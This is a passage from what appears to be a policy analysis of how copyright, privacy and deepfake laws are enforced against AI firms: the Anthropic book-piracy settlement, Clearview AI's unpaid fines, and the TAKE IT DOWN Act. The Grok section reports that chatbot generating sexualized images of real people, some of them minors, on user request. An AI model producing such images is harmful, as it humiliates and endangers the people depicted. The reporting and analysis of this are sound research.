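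A court was unlikely to award anything close to the maximum. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion on Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) notes that a judge could cut an excessive verdict and that the authors might have lost at trial or on appeal. Still, a company that could not survive the worst outcome had good reason to avoid a jury. Anthropic told an appeals court that the class ruling put "inordinate pressure" on it to settle whatever the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). Law360 reported that the company called the situation a "death-knell". Anthropic agreed to settle 39 days after the class ruling, about three months before the trial date.

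Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. By then owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Lawyers' fees and other costs will take about $122 million. That leaves roughly $2,850 per listed work before interest, which the author and publisher often split. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. Some authors had also wanted it to delete its models, but the settlement does not require that.

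The authors' law firms had worked about 22,500 hours by December 2025 with no guarantee of payment. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they had requested, which was 3.75 times the value of their past and projected hours at their usual rates. Private lawyers supplied the enforcement capacity in this case because the damages clause and the class-action rules made it worth the risk, so the text of the law helped create the capacity to enforce it.

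The legal text also limited who could benefit. Anthropic had downloaded up to seven million copies of books, many of them duplicates, but a book qualified only if it had a timely US copyright registration. Several Italian publishers were among those who unsuccessfully asked the court to widen the class. They can still sue over the books left out, but without the class's bargaining power.

### Images in London and lyrics in Munich

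The photo library Getty Images had good evidence that Stability AI had used its pictures, including distorted versions of Getty's watermark on some images from Stable Diffusion. But UK copyright law covers copying that takes place in the UK, and Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* explains that by the trial in London, Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK. It dropped the training claim. According to the transcript of *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge later had the withdrawal noted in the court's order so that nobody could suggest the court had ruled on the claim.

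Getty was left with a claim that Stability had imported an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the UK. The judge rejected it in November 2025 because Stable Diffusion does not store the pictures it learned from. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

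Getty had a named defendant, expensive lawyers and evidence of copying, but still lost on jurisdiction. If the training took place abroad, a larger legal budget would not have helped. Parliament could change the outcome in such cases by extending liability to imported models whose training would have been unlawful in the UK, and the Court of Appeal could have a similar effect by reading "infringing copy" broadly.

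A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich reached a different result in a case about song lyrics. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from their training data and do not store particular texts, and that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to produce. The court found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It held that the model contained a copy of them and that OpenAI was responsible for both that copy and the output. OpenAI could still appeal when the court issued the judgment.

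Anyone with a ChatGPT account could have repeated GEMA's test, so GEMA did not need internal messages or a list of training data. This kind of proof works best for famous texts that appear many times in the training data, and for chatbots without good filters. An obscure novelist whose book was used to train the same model would probably find nothing with such a test.

### US courts since Bartz

Two days after Alsup's ruling on fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district decided a similar case in favour of Meta. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) reports that he found Meta's training highly transformative, so the 13 authors had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, and they had no evidence of such harm. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but Chhabria treated the downloads as a step towards training, disagreeing with Alsup on the point that cost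 Anthropic $1.5 billion.

A third case concerned Ross, a start-up that trained a legal research tool on a competitor's editorial material. In October 2026 the technology news site TechSpot reported that a court had rejected Ross's fair-use defence. An earlier decision in the case was based partly on the fact that Ross was building a direct competitor. Alsup had distinguished that decision from Bartz because Ross's tool found existing court opinions and did not write new text.

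The largest group of cases is in New York, before Judge Stein, who dismissed Ziff Davis's robots.txt claim. Microsoft has asked Stein to rule that training on books and news articles is fair use, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*. Until higher courts settle the question, a developer cannot know whether it owes nothing for training or owes statutory damages on every registered work it copied. That uncertainty may encourage some companies to buy licences.

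### Laws that require a description of the data

Authors would depend less on discovery if developers had to describe their training data in advance. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The EU's AI Act also requires a public summary from developers of general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top 10%. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

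Neither law requires a list of individual works, so a novelist cannot look up a book by title. California's statute sets no penalty of its own, whereas the EU's AI Office can impose fines. Anyone can see whether a company has posted a summary, but checking its accuracy usually requires access to the training data. The summaries resemble the self-reported income in the Danish tax experiment because no third party sends a regulator a matching record of what a developer downloaded.

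A truthful summary of training data might not have revealed Anthropic's pirate libraries either. Fortune (2026) says the company used pirated books to train Claude. Court records show that it trained some models on parts of the pirated collections, but Anthropic states in the settlement that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Both accounts can be true if the company never released those models. Both disclosure laws cover the training data of systems that reach the public, while Alsup's ruling concerned books that Anthropic had collected and kept. If Anthropic's statement is correct, it could have omitted both libraries from its summaries without breaking either law.

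### Whether $1.5 billion was just a price

The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal closed the case without setting a precedent. Anthropic kept its models and admitted no liability in court. A competitor could conclude that a company can copy works first and pay for it later, once it has grown rich.

Pirating the books cost Anthropic more than buying them would have. At an assumed $20 each, seven million books would have cost $140 million before scanning, less than a tenth of the $1.5 billion settlement. But piracy also saved time. Anthropic had the pirated books in 2021 and 2022 and did not begin buying in bulk until 2024. If having them early sped up its research in a fast-moving market, the head start could have been worth more than the settlement, though outsiders have no good way to estimate its value.

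The settlement also gave Anthropic fewer rights than buying the books would have, since a buyer could have kept them. It covers only past copying, so the company would face new claims if it pirated the same books again, and authors can still sue over anything Claude produces.

Copyright law changed how Anthropic acquired books before authors sued the company. According to internal records quoted in the *Order on Fair Use*, it had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". In February 2024, six months before the lawsuit, it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and it later bought millions of print books. Authors had already sued OpenAI when Anthropic made the hire, so the risk was clear. The threat of liability was enough to make Anthropic start buying books, but it kept the pirated files, and authors received money for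 those only because they sued.

Authors gained little from the purchases themselves. Anthropic's new hire sent publishers an email or two about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Many of the print copies Anthropic bought were second-hand, and authors normally receive no royalty on those. Alsup's ruling made this approach more attractive by allowing a company to scan a used book and train on it without a licence.

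Evidence of a wider shift towards licensing is mixed. Alsup noted that another large technology company had licensed books for training from a major publisher, and OpenAI has signed deals with many news publishers. Getty reached an agreement with OpenAI in June 2026, but *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* (Gould, 2026) describes it as a display agreement, so the deal is weak evidence that OpenAI is paying to train on the pictures. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the New York court that robust licensing markets for AI training already exist. It has a stake in that claim, because a judge who accepts it is more likely to count unpaid licence fees as market harm and so reject fair use.

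## Clearview AI: privacy fines on a face database built by scraping

Clearview AI is a New York company that sells a search engine for faces. By 2021, European regulators knew what it was doing and who was responsible, whereas the writers who sued Anthropic needed that company's internal records to learn what it had copied. Five of these regulators have since fined Clearview about €100 million in total, but there is no public sign that it has paid any of it.

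Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI in 2017. Its crawlers collect photos of faces from social media, news sites and other public pages. An algorithm converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers describing its geometry. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns photos with similar vectors and links to the pages they came from. Those pages can reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion, as the Seventh Circuit explained in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026).

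Few people had heard of Clearview until the New York Times described it in January 2020. It had about three billion images then and ten billion by October 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*. By May 2025 it had more than 60 billion, as Vlačihová reports in *60 miliard tváří* on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz.

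### Five fines and several bans

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, can apply to a company with no office in Europe, for example if it processes data about people in the EU to monitor their behaviour there. The UK kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. Under the GDPR, an ordinary photo is not biometric data, but a face vector used to identify someone is. Companies may process such data only under narrow exceptions such as explicit consent, and Clearview does not ask the people in its database for consent. The Dutch regulator also rejected the company's business interests as a justification for the processing, according to the Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024).

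| Country | Date of decision | Fine | What is known of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No sign of payment |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Regulator failed to collect |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | Regulator failed to collect |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Clearview is contesting the fine in court |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview calls the fine unenforceable |

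The four EU fines total €90.5 million (The Next Web, *The Dutch are having none of Clearview AI harvesting your photos*, 2024). Computable (2024) reported that the French and Greek regulators had been unable to make Clearview pay. Vlačihová adds that in Greece even the attempt to serve the decision on the company failed. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal. Its chief legal officer called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable" in a statement to the Associated Press (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog*, 2024).

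Regulators also ordered Clearview to change its practices. The Greek authority ordered it to delete data and banned further processing. The Austrian authority imposed no fine, but in May 2023 it ordered Clearview to erase the complainant's data and name a representative in the EU, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The Dutch authority issued four orders, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties for ignoring them, but Clearview has little reason to worry about those penalties when it is already not paying €30.5 million.

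### Out of reach

European regulators completed every step in penalizing Clearview except collecting the fines. If a Dutch company refuses to pay a fine, the authorities can seize money from its bank account or take its property. But Clearview is based in New York and says it has no customers in the EU, so European authorities have no obvious assets to seize. They would need help from an American court, and American courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' fines.

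To address part of this problem, Article 27 of the GDPR requires a foreign company covered by the law to appoint a representative in the EU whom regulators can contact. Vlačihová notes that Clearview has never appointed one, which makes it harder to deliver documents. Regulators have treated the missing representative as a further violation, but they cannot enforce Article 27 against Clearview any more easily than the rest of the law.

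A regulator and a privacy group have therefore looked at punishing Clearview's managers personally. In September 2024 Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, said it would investigate whether it could fine them. In October 2025 noyb, a privacy group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against the company and its managers. Some GDPR violations are crimes in Austria, and noyb argues that criminal procedure would let prosecutors act against individuals and across the EU. It says executives could face jail, "in particular if traveling to Europe".

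A complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and managers who stay in the United States would still be hard to bring to trial. But even without a trial, personal liability could limit where they travel. A company with no business in Europe can stay away indefinitely, but its executives might want to attend a conference in Paris or visit relatives in Vienna.

Wolfsen also threatened Clearview's customers, saying that Dutch organisations that use the service "may therefore expect hefty fines", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Clearview AI Fined €30.5m by Dutch Watchdog Over Illegal Data Collection*. This threat is much more credible, because a Dutch police force or shop has an address, a budget and staff in the Netherlands. The threat can keep Clearview from selling there, but it doesn't stop customers elsewhere from searching for Dutch faces.

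Enforcement also depends on political will, since Clearview's most likely customers are public bodies. In 2024 Germany's governing parties proposed letting the federal police use similar databases, shortly after journalists using a comparable tool helped find a terrorism suspect who had been in hiding for decades.

### The British appeal

According to noyb, the UK is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. The dispute there is about what the law covers. In 2023 a first tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK privacy regulator, had lacked jurisdiction to issue the fine and the enforcement notice that accompanied it. The Upper Tribunal allowed the ICO's appeal in part in October 2025. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) records that Clearview later obtained permission to appeal. The Court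 of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026 and has yet to rule.

Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK, in which case Privacy International argues that the company must lose. If it does not, the judges must decide the second issue, whether its processing "relates to" monitoring by its customers. The third is whether Clearview falls outside the law because those customers are foreign governments. Privacy International replies that a state may be immune from British privacy law, but a private contractor does not become immune by working for one.

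If Clearview wins on that last point, the legal text will be the obstacle for the ICO. If the ICO wins, it would be in roughly the same position as the Dutch regulator, with a valid fine and no obvious way to collect it.

Even so, Clearview has defended the case through three levels of court, which suggests it thinks the British decision could harm it. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. Such an order may be hard to carry out, partly because Clearview generally does not know the names or addresses of the people in its database and has no simple way to pick out UK residents.

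### What Illinois residents could do

Americans could sue without waiting for a regulator. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, forbids private companies to profit from biometric data such as face geometry, or to collect it without written consent. People whose data a company has taken can sue for at least $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees, and can ask the court to order the company to stop. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case over its face-recognition software.

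Plaintiffs filed the first federal class action against Clearview four days after the New York Times article. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued separately in an Illinois court, seeking an order against the company but no damages. Clearview settled the ACLU case in May 2022, accepting a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA and agreeing to let Illinois residents opt out.

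The ban had a visible effect. Clearview's customers had included private companies such as the department store Macy's, but since the settlement, if not earlier, they have been only federal and state agencies and their contractors. Clearview has also extended its opt-out programme to other states, such as California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it.

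Clearview ignored the Dutch regulator but has adjusted to the law in Virginia. Jurisdiction is one difference, because a US court can punish a US company for disobeying its orders. But the American rules also require less, since handling opt-out requests is far easier than removing everyone in a country from the database. Clearview might have resisted an American order to remove everyone just as hard.

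### Suing a company that cannot pay

The class action, which sought money, went much worse. Eleven lawsuits became one case on behalf of nearly everyone in the United States whose face had appeared online. If the database held a million people from Illinois, damages of $1,000 each would come to $1 billion, more than four times the company's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. An April 2026 ruling in another case limits BIPA damages to one recovery per person instead of one per scan, even in lawsuits already under way (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). That prevents larger sums but doesn't reduce the $1 billion figure, which already assumes one payment per person.

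Clearview could not have paid even a small part of this. The retired judge who mediated the talks had seen its confidential accounts and concluded that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. The company had relied on investors and government contracts, and the contracts had dried up during the litigation. If it had gone bankrupt, secured creditors would have been paid first, and the class might have received nothing.

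The Seventh Circuit and the lower court both describe the unusual settlement that followed. The class would receive the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $51.75 million, if the company went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the claim to an investor or, until September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval.

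Lawyers would have taken 39.1% of any payout. The administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, so at the January 2024 valuation the average claimant would have received roughly $250 to $485. Clearview had no list of names, so the administrator had to use online advertisements to look for class members, whereas Anthropic's catalogues had helped to identify the owners of the pirated books.

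All eight original class representatives refused the deal. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had proposed other strategies, including settling only for restrictions on Clearview's conduct, litigating until the company went bankrupt, and suing its customers. The lead lawyers found four new representatives. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia also objected. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that they complained the deal did nothing to stop Clearview from using class members' data. Other objectors pointed out that the victims would profit only if the business they had sued over did well.

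The trial judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit threw it out in July 2026. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each and people in most other states one, and nobody had represented only the people getting one share. The court had no objection in principle to giving class members a stake in the company as payment, or to the lack of a ban. The case went back to the trial court, and more than six years after the first lawsuit, the class has received no money.

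The usual explanation for Europe's unpaid fines, that regulators lack legal power over Clearview, seems incomplete. The American plaintiffs had jurisdiction, a strong statute and access to Clearview's accounts, and they have not collected either. The EU fines total about $100 million, and even a regulator with full legal power would probably have bankrupted the company before collecting them all. Bankruptcy might have suited the regulators, whose main aim was to stop the processing. But the ACLU's court order changed Clearview's conduct without depending on the company's ability to pay.

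### Whether the fines kept Clearview out of Europe

An unpaid fine can still work if it drives a company out of the market. Clearview says it has no EU customers, but the timing suggests that the fines were not the reason. When noyb, Privacy International and others filed their complaints in 2021, before any of the five fines, Clearview said that it "has never had any contracts with any EU customer" and was not available to them. The statement is reported in *EU advocacy groups file claims against Clearview AI*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. If it was true, the fines did not end any existing EU contracts.

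The statement comes from the company and would not cover free trials. If it is true, the law itself may have succeeded in keeping Clearview out of Europe. A European police force that contracts with a company whose service regulators have declared illegal takes a legal risk of its own, whether or not Clearview ever pays its fines. The Dutch warning to customers made that risk explicit. Nobody outside the company knows how much business it would otherwise have had in Europe, so the size of this effect is a guess.

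The earlier sanctions did not stop the scraping. In 2024 the Dutch authority found that Clearview was continuing its violations despite knowing about those sanctions. Its database then held more than 30 billion photos, and a year later it held about twice as many. European law may well stop the police in Rotterdam from using Clearview to identify someone in the street, but an American agency can still search for that person's face.

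## Sexual deepfakes and the duty to take them down

A sexual deepfake is a fake nude or sexual image of a real person. Almost anyone can now make one with AI from an ordinary photo. In October 2023, classmates of two American high-school students made such images from the students' social media pictures. Miers (2025) traces the US federal law on sexual deepfakes to the outrage that followed, in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*.

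According to *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), people whose intimate images spread without their consent suffer distress, isolation and career damage, and some have killed themselves. Labelling an image as AI-made would prevent little of this, because a fake can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

The maker of an image can be hard to identify. The court reporter Peter Beck recounts how an Ohio woman received threats and AI-made sexual images of herself from unknown numbers, and one of the friends she confided in was the sender. The platform that shows an image is easier to identify, and its staff can delete the image without knowing who made it. European regulators found no Clearview assets to seize, but the largest social networks have offices and money in the United States, so authorities there can act against them to limit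 images that spread in public.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

On 19 May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexually explicit "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without that person's consent. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the image must also not be a matter of public concern, and the publisher must intend or cause harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

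Platforms had another year to prepare, until 19 May 2026. Websites and apps that carry users' content must now let people report intimate images of themselves, real or fake. They must remove a reported image within 48 hours, along with any identical copies they know of. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a good-faith statement that the image is non-consensual. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these rules and can seek up to $53,088 per violation.

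Speed matters because posts get most of their attention early. Li and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaks within 30 hours, so even a platform that meets the deadline may act after most viewers have seen the post. The victim may also have to report an edited copy separately, because it is not identical to the original.

### Two ways to report the same picture

Before the Act, Li and colleagues tested how X, formerly Twitter, handled reports of such images. They used AI to make five nude pictures of women who do not exist and posted each one ten times from new accounts. Posing as the women, they reported half of the 50 posts as copyright infringement and the other half under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity.

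| Result | Copyright report | Nudity report |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The 25 removals may reflect only five decisions, because X deleted all the copyright-reported posts of each woman within minutes of each other. Even then, with five decisions on each side, chance would produce a split this complete in favour of copyright only once in 252 tries. A stronger objection is that the reports differed in more than their legal basis. Copyright reports had to include a street address and a legal statement, and X had asked for more information when the team tried a shorter version.

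X had the staff and tools to remove these pictures within a day, but the law gave it a reason to do so only when it received a copyright notice. A platform that ignores valid copyright notices risks having to pay damages, whereas a US law known as Section 230 shields platforms from most liability for what their users post. This is strong evidence that legal text matters, although the text worked by letting copyright owners sue for damages themselves.

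X's public promise to remove sexual deepfakes made no difference. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their promises about robots.txt in an experiment where any site owner could check their own server logs, but few outsiders see how a platform handles a private report.

Copyright is a poor substitute for a right to removal. A victim usually owns the copyright only if she took the picture herself. X also passes the name and address in a copyright report to the person who posted the image, who may be her stalker.

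In *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, Li told Hindi (2026) that the Act could fix the failure the team had found at X. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since the duty took effect. The closest equivalent is from Indicator, a publication on digital deception, which looked for reporting forms on 16 platforms in May 2026. By the deadline, it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but Apple's App Store, and X had added an option that names the Act. Companies evidently responded to the deadline, but having a form does not show that they remove the images people report.

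### Enforcement since the deadline

The FTC began by sending letters to companies. On 11 May its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, reminded 15 large companies, including X and Meta, of their new duty. On 20 May the FTC warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It said they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request removal. The Act does not ban the tools, so a company could apparently fix that violation by adding a removal request form and still sell fake nudes.

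The agency also opened a complaints website and was still explaining how to use it in September, in the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). There is no public sign of a penalty against a platform under the Act. The agency also does not appear to have published how many complaints it has received, how many investigations it has opened or how many staff work on them. Federal investigations often take longer than six months, so it is too early to treat the lack of penalties as a failure.

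The FTC may lack the capacity to enforce the law, however. Its proposed budget in 2025 was $425.7 million, the same as the year before. Ferguson told Congress that the agency needed more resources for the new law, including a separate computer system to store explicit images during investigations. In CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act*, Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, argues that the job needs people and technology on the scale of a major social media company. The FTC would need that much if it had to check every report, but far less if a few cases against large platforms persuaded the others to comply.

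Political will may be a bigger problem. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that she expected platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences whether or not they complied. Her prediction remains untested because no one has been penalized.

Prosecutors have had more visible results. In September 2026, a judge sentenced James Strahler, the sender in the Ohio case and the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Most of that term must come from his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. He had confessed two days after the woman went to the police, but they charged him with a minor offence, and three months later he started again.

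By July 2026 the Justice Department had charged at least two other people under the Act. The FBI traced one of them, a New Jersey man accused of posting fakes of famous women, by matching his profile picture on an adult site to his driver's licence records. Prosecutors say his page had at least 2.1 million visits. Neither he nor the other defendant, a 20-year-old from Texas, has stood trial yet. Three cases in more than a year are very few compared with the number of such images online, and these suspects were unusually easy to find.

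In June 2026 US authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the sites, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The operation succeeded where Europe's privacy regulators had failed with Clearview, partly because France could bring its own criminal charges. American control of the .com registry also let investigators take the sites offline without reaching whoever ran them.

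It is less clear that criminal law deters people who make these images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied three forums and found that new US regulation had not reduced activity there. The paper appeared in February, before the platform duty, the seizures and Strahler's sentence, so it cannot show whether enforcement has changed anything since.

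### Grok's images on X

In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added image editing to its chatbot, Grok. Grok is built into X, where users can reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to change her clothes, and Grok posts the result in the same conversation. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that someone previously needed a special tool, a source photo and a separate place to publish the fake, whereas Grok could do everything in one public reply.

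The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualized images of real people, some of them minors, in the following weeks. Musk at first joined in, asking Grok to put his face on a picture of a man in a bikini and calling the result "perfect". After reports about images of children, he said that people using Grok that way would "suffer consequences", according to Techdirt.

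Governments could easily detect the problem because it was happening in public. In early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. According to a news report cited in *It Takes a Forum* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also investigated X. It acted under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10%. It is unclear how far either investigation has got.

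X moved image generation behind a paid tier. An audit that Fontana and colleagues cite argues that this made money from the feature without dealing with the risk. Their own data suggest the problem persisted. Between 19 February and 27 March they collected about two million public conversations with Grok and examined 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged suspicious cases and a person checked them. In 1,526 conversations (3.05%), Grok had produced a sexualized image of a real person at a user's request. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person pictured; excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. No comparable figure exists for January, so nobody can say how much X's changes helped.

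Nine accounts made 20% of the requests for these images that Grok fulfilled, and 170 repeat users made 56%. X could easily have started by suspending the nine accounts, although their owners could have opened new ones. Three university researchers were able to find these cases from outside the company with ten accounts and a freely available model, so X's failure to stop them looks more like a lack of will than a lack of capacity.

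Even if its takedown duty had been in force when these images appeared, the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have helped only some of the victims, because it covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct. About 42% of the conversations included a request to remove clothing or expose more of the body, but other users asked for bikinis or bunny suits. Someone whom Grok has put in a bikini can complain to X but probably has no right under the Act to have the picture removed, and a larger FTC could not change that.

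Individual users have faced consequences sooner than xAI has. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. In July xAI sued one such user, while itself facing lawsuits from people who say it should be liable for what Grok produces.

### App stores, advertisers and payment firms

Most nudify tools get much less public attention than Grok, but many reach customers through Apple's and Google's app stores. Both companies prohibit such apps. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (October 2026) that its test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps that could undress people in photos or put them in explicit videos. Some apps kept working on the test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores.

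The group says the 135 apps have been downloaded 5.5 billion times and have earned $3.9 billion. Those totals cover all uses of the apps. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, attributes the $3.9 billion to Apple and Google and gives Grok as an example of a nudify app, but people also use Grok to check facts and argue about politics. The amount earned from fake nudes is probably much smaller, and nobody outside the companies knows what it is.

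Apple and Google can remove an app whenever they like, but first they have to recognize that it makes sexual deepfakes. Sherman cites a Wired investigation that found more than 400 apps that could make them, many of which looked like ordinary AI apps. Yet outsiders keep finding these apps with far less staff and information than Apple and Google have. In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that the two companies remove 13 nudify apps.

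Nudify companies also need advertising and a way to collect payment. Meta has sued the company behind one network of nudify apps, according to a news report listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal duty for payment firms, hosting companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve. Losing one supplier can be enough to close a site. MrDeepFakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes, shut down in May 2025, saying that a service provider had permanently cut it off.

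Some legislatures have targeted the tools directly. The EU plans to ban nudify apps as part of a package of AI rule changes. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models too, since anyone can download models tuned to depict particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 such models.

Minnesota already has a ban, and xAI has challenged it as a violation of free speech. In September a federal judge declined to block the law for now, citing xAI's delay of almost three months before suing. Techdirt's Mike Masnick, who has little sympathy for Musk, still thinks the law is unconstitutional. The law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even when the person in the picture has consented. If higher courts agree with Masnick, Minnesota will lose its ban because of how legislators drafted it.

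### False reports and missed images

Miers calls the TAKE IT DOWN Act "a weapon of mass censorship" because people can use it to remove lawful posts. Expected penalties support part of this objection. If a post is worth one dollar to a platform, deleting it is cheaper whenever the chance of a $53,088 fine exceeds 0.002%. Large platforms therefore have a strong reason to remove almost anything reported to them, even if the FTC rarely acts. For the same reason, the FTC could get high compliance from them with few cases.

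The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the Act, unlike US copyright law, gives the person who posted an image no process for contesting its removal. Platforms that remove lawful posts in good faith are immune from liability. Pfefferkorn worries about false reports against transgender people, sex workers and critics of the government. Trump gave some support to the worry about critics when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too".

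Defenders of the law can argue that requiring a signature and contact details with each request should deter some false reports, and that a slower process would leave real victims exposed during the hours when most people see the image. Neither argument justifies the Act's lack of an appeal after removal, because an appeal at that stage would not delay the removal. Nobody appears to have published figures on wrongful removals since May, so the size of the problem is unknown.

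The Act also misses many images. Some circulate in private groups through disappearing messages. The law covers messaging services, but a victim cannot report an image she has never seen. Even when images are public, she has to search for them, report them and keep checking whether they have reappeared elsewhere.

Small sites that exist to host such material have little reason to cooperate. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of those names, including about one in six of the women's. Only eight of the 50 members, all women, had manipulated images still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that paired their biography or portrait with a link to a nudify tool. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU, while the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms.

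These sites still depend on search engines for visitors. For 26 members, the searches turned up records from domains that had already gone offline, for example after a seizure. Shultz and colleagues want search engines to automatically remove every result for a domain once authorities have seized it, so that victims do not have to ask individually.

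## Actors' and singers' likenesses, and labels on AI-made media

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only nude and sexually explicit images, so an actor whose voice is cloned to sell a dental plan has to rely on a likeness right. This is a person's legal claim to control the use of their face, voice or body in media. Film stars and ordinary people often hold the same right, but stars have agents, lawyers and a union to find violations and act on them. Comparing the two groups gives a rough test of how much enforcement capacity matters.

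### Who can sue, and whom they can sue

Most US states recognize a right of publicity, which lets people object when others use their identity commercially. Under California's statute, anyone who knowingly uses a person's voice or likeness to advertise or sell something without consent owes at least $750. The defendant is usually the advertiser. A fan who posts a fake film scene as a joke may owe nothing, because many of these laws require a commercial purpose and the US Constitution protects parody and much fiction.

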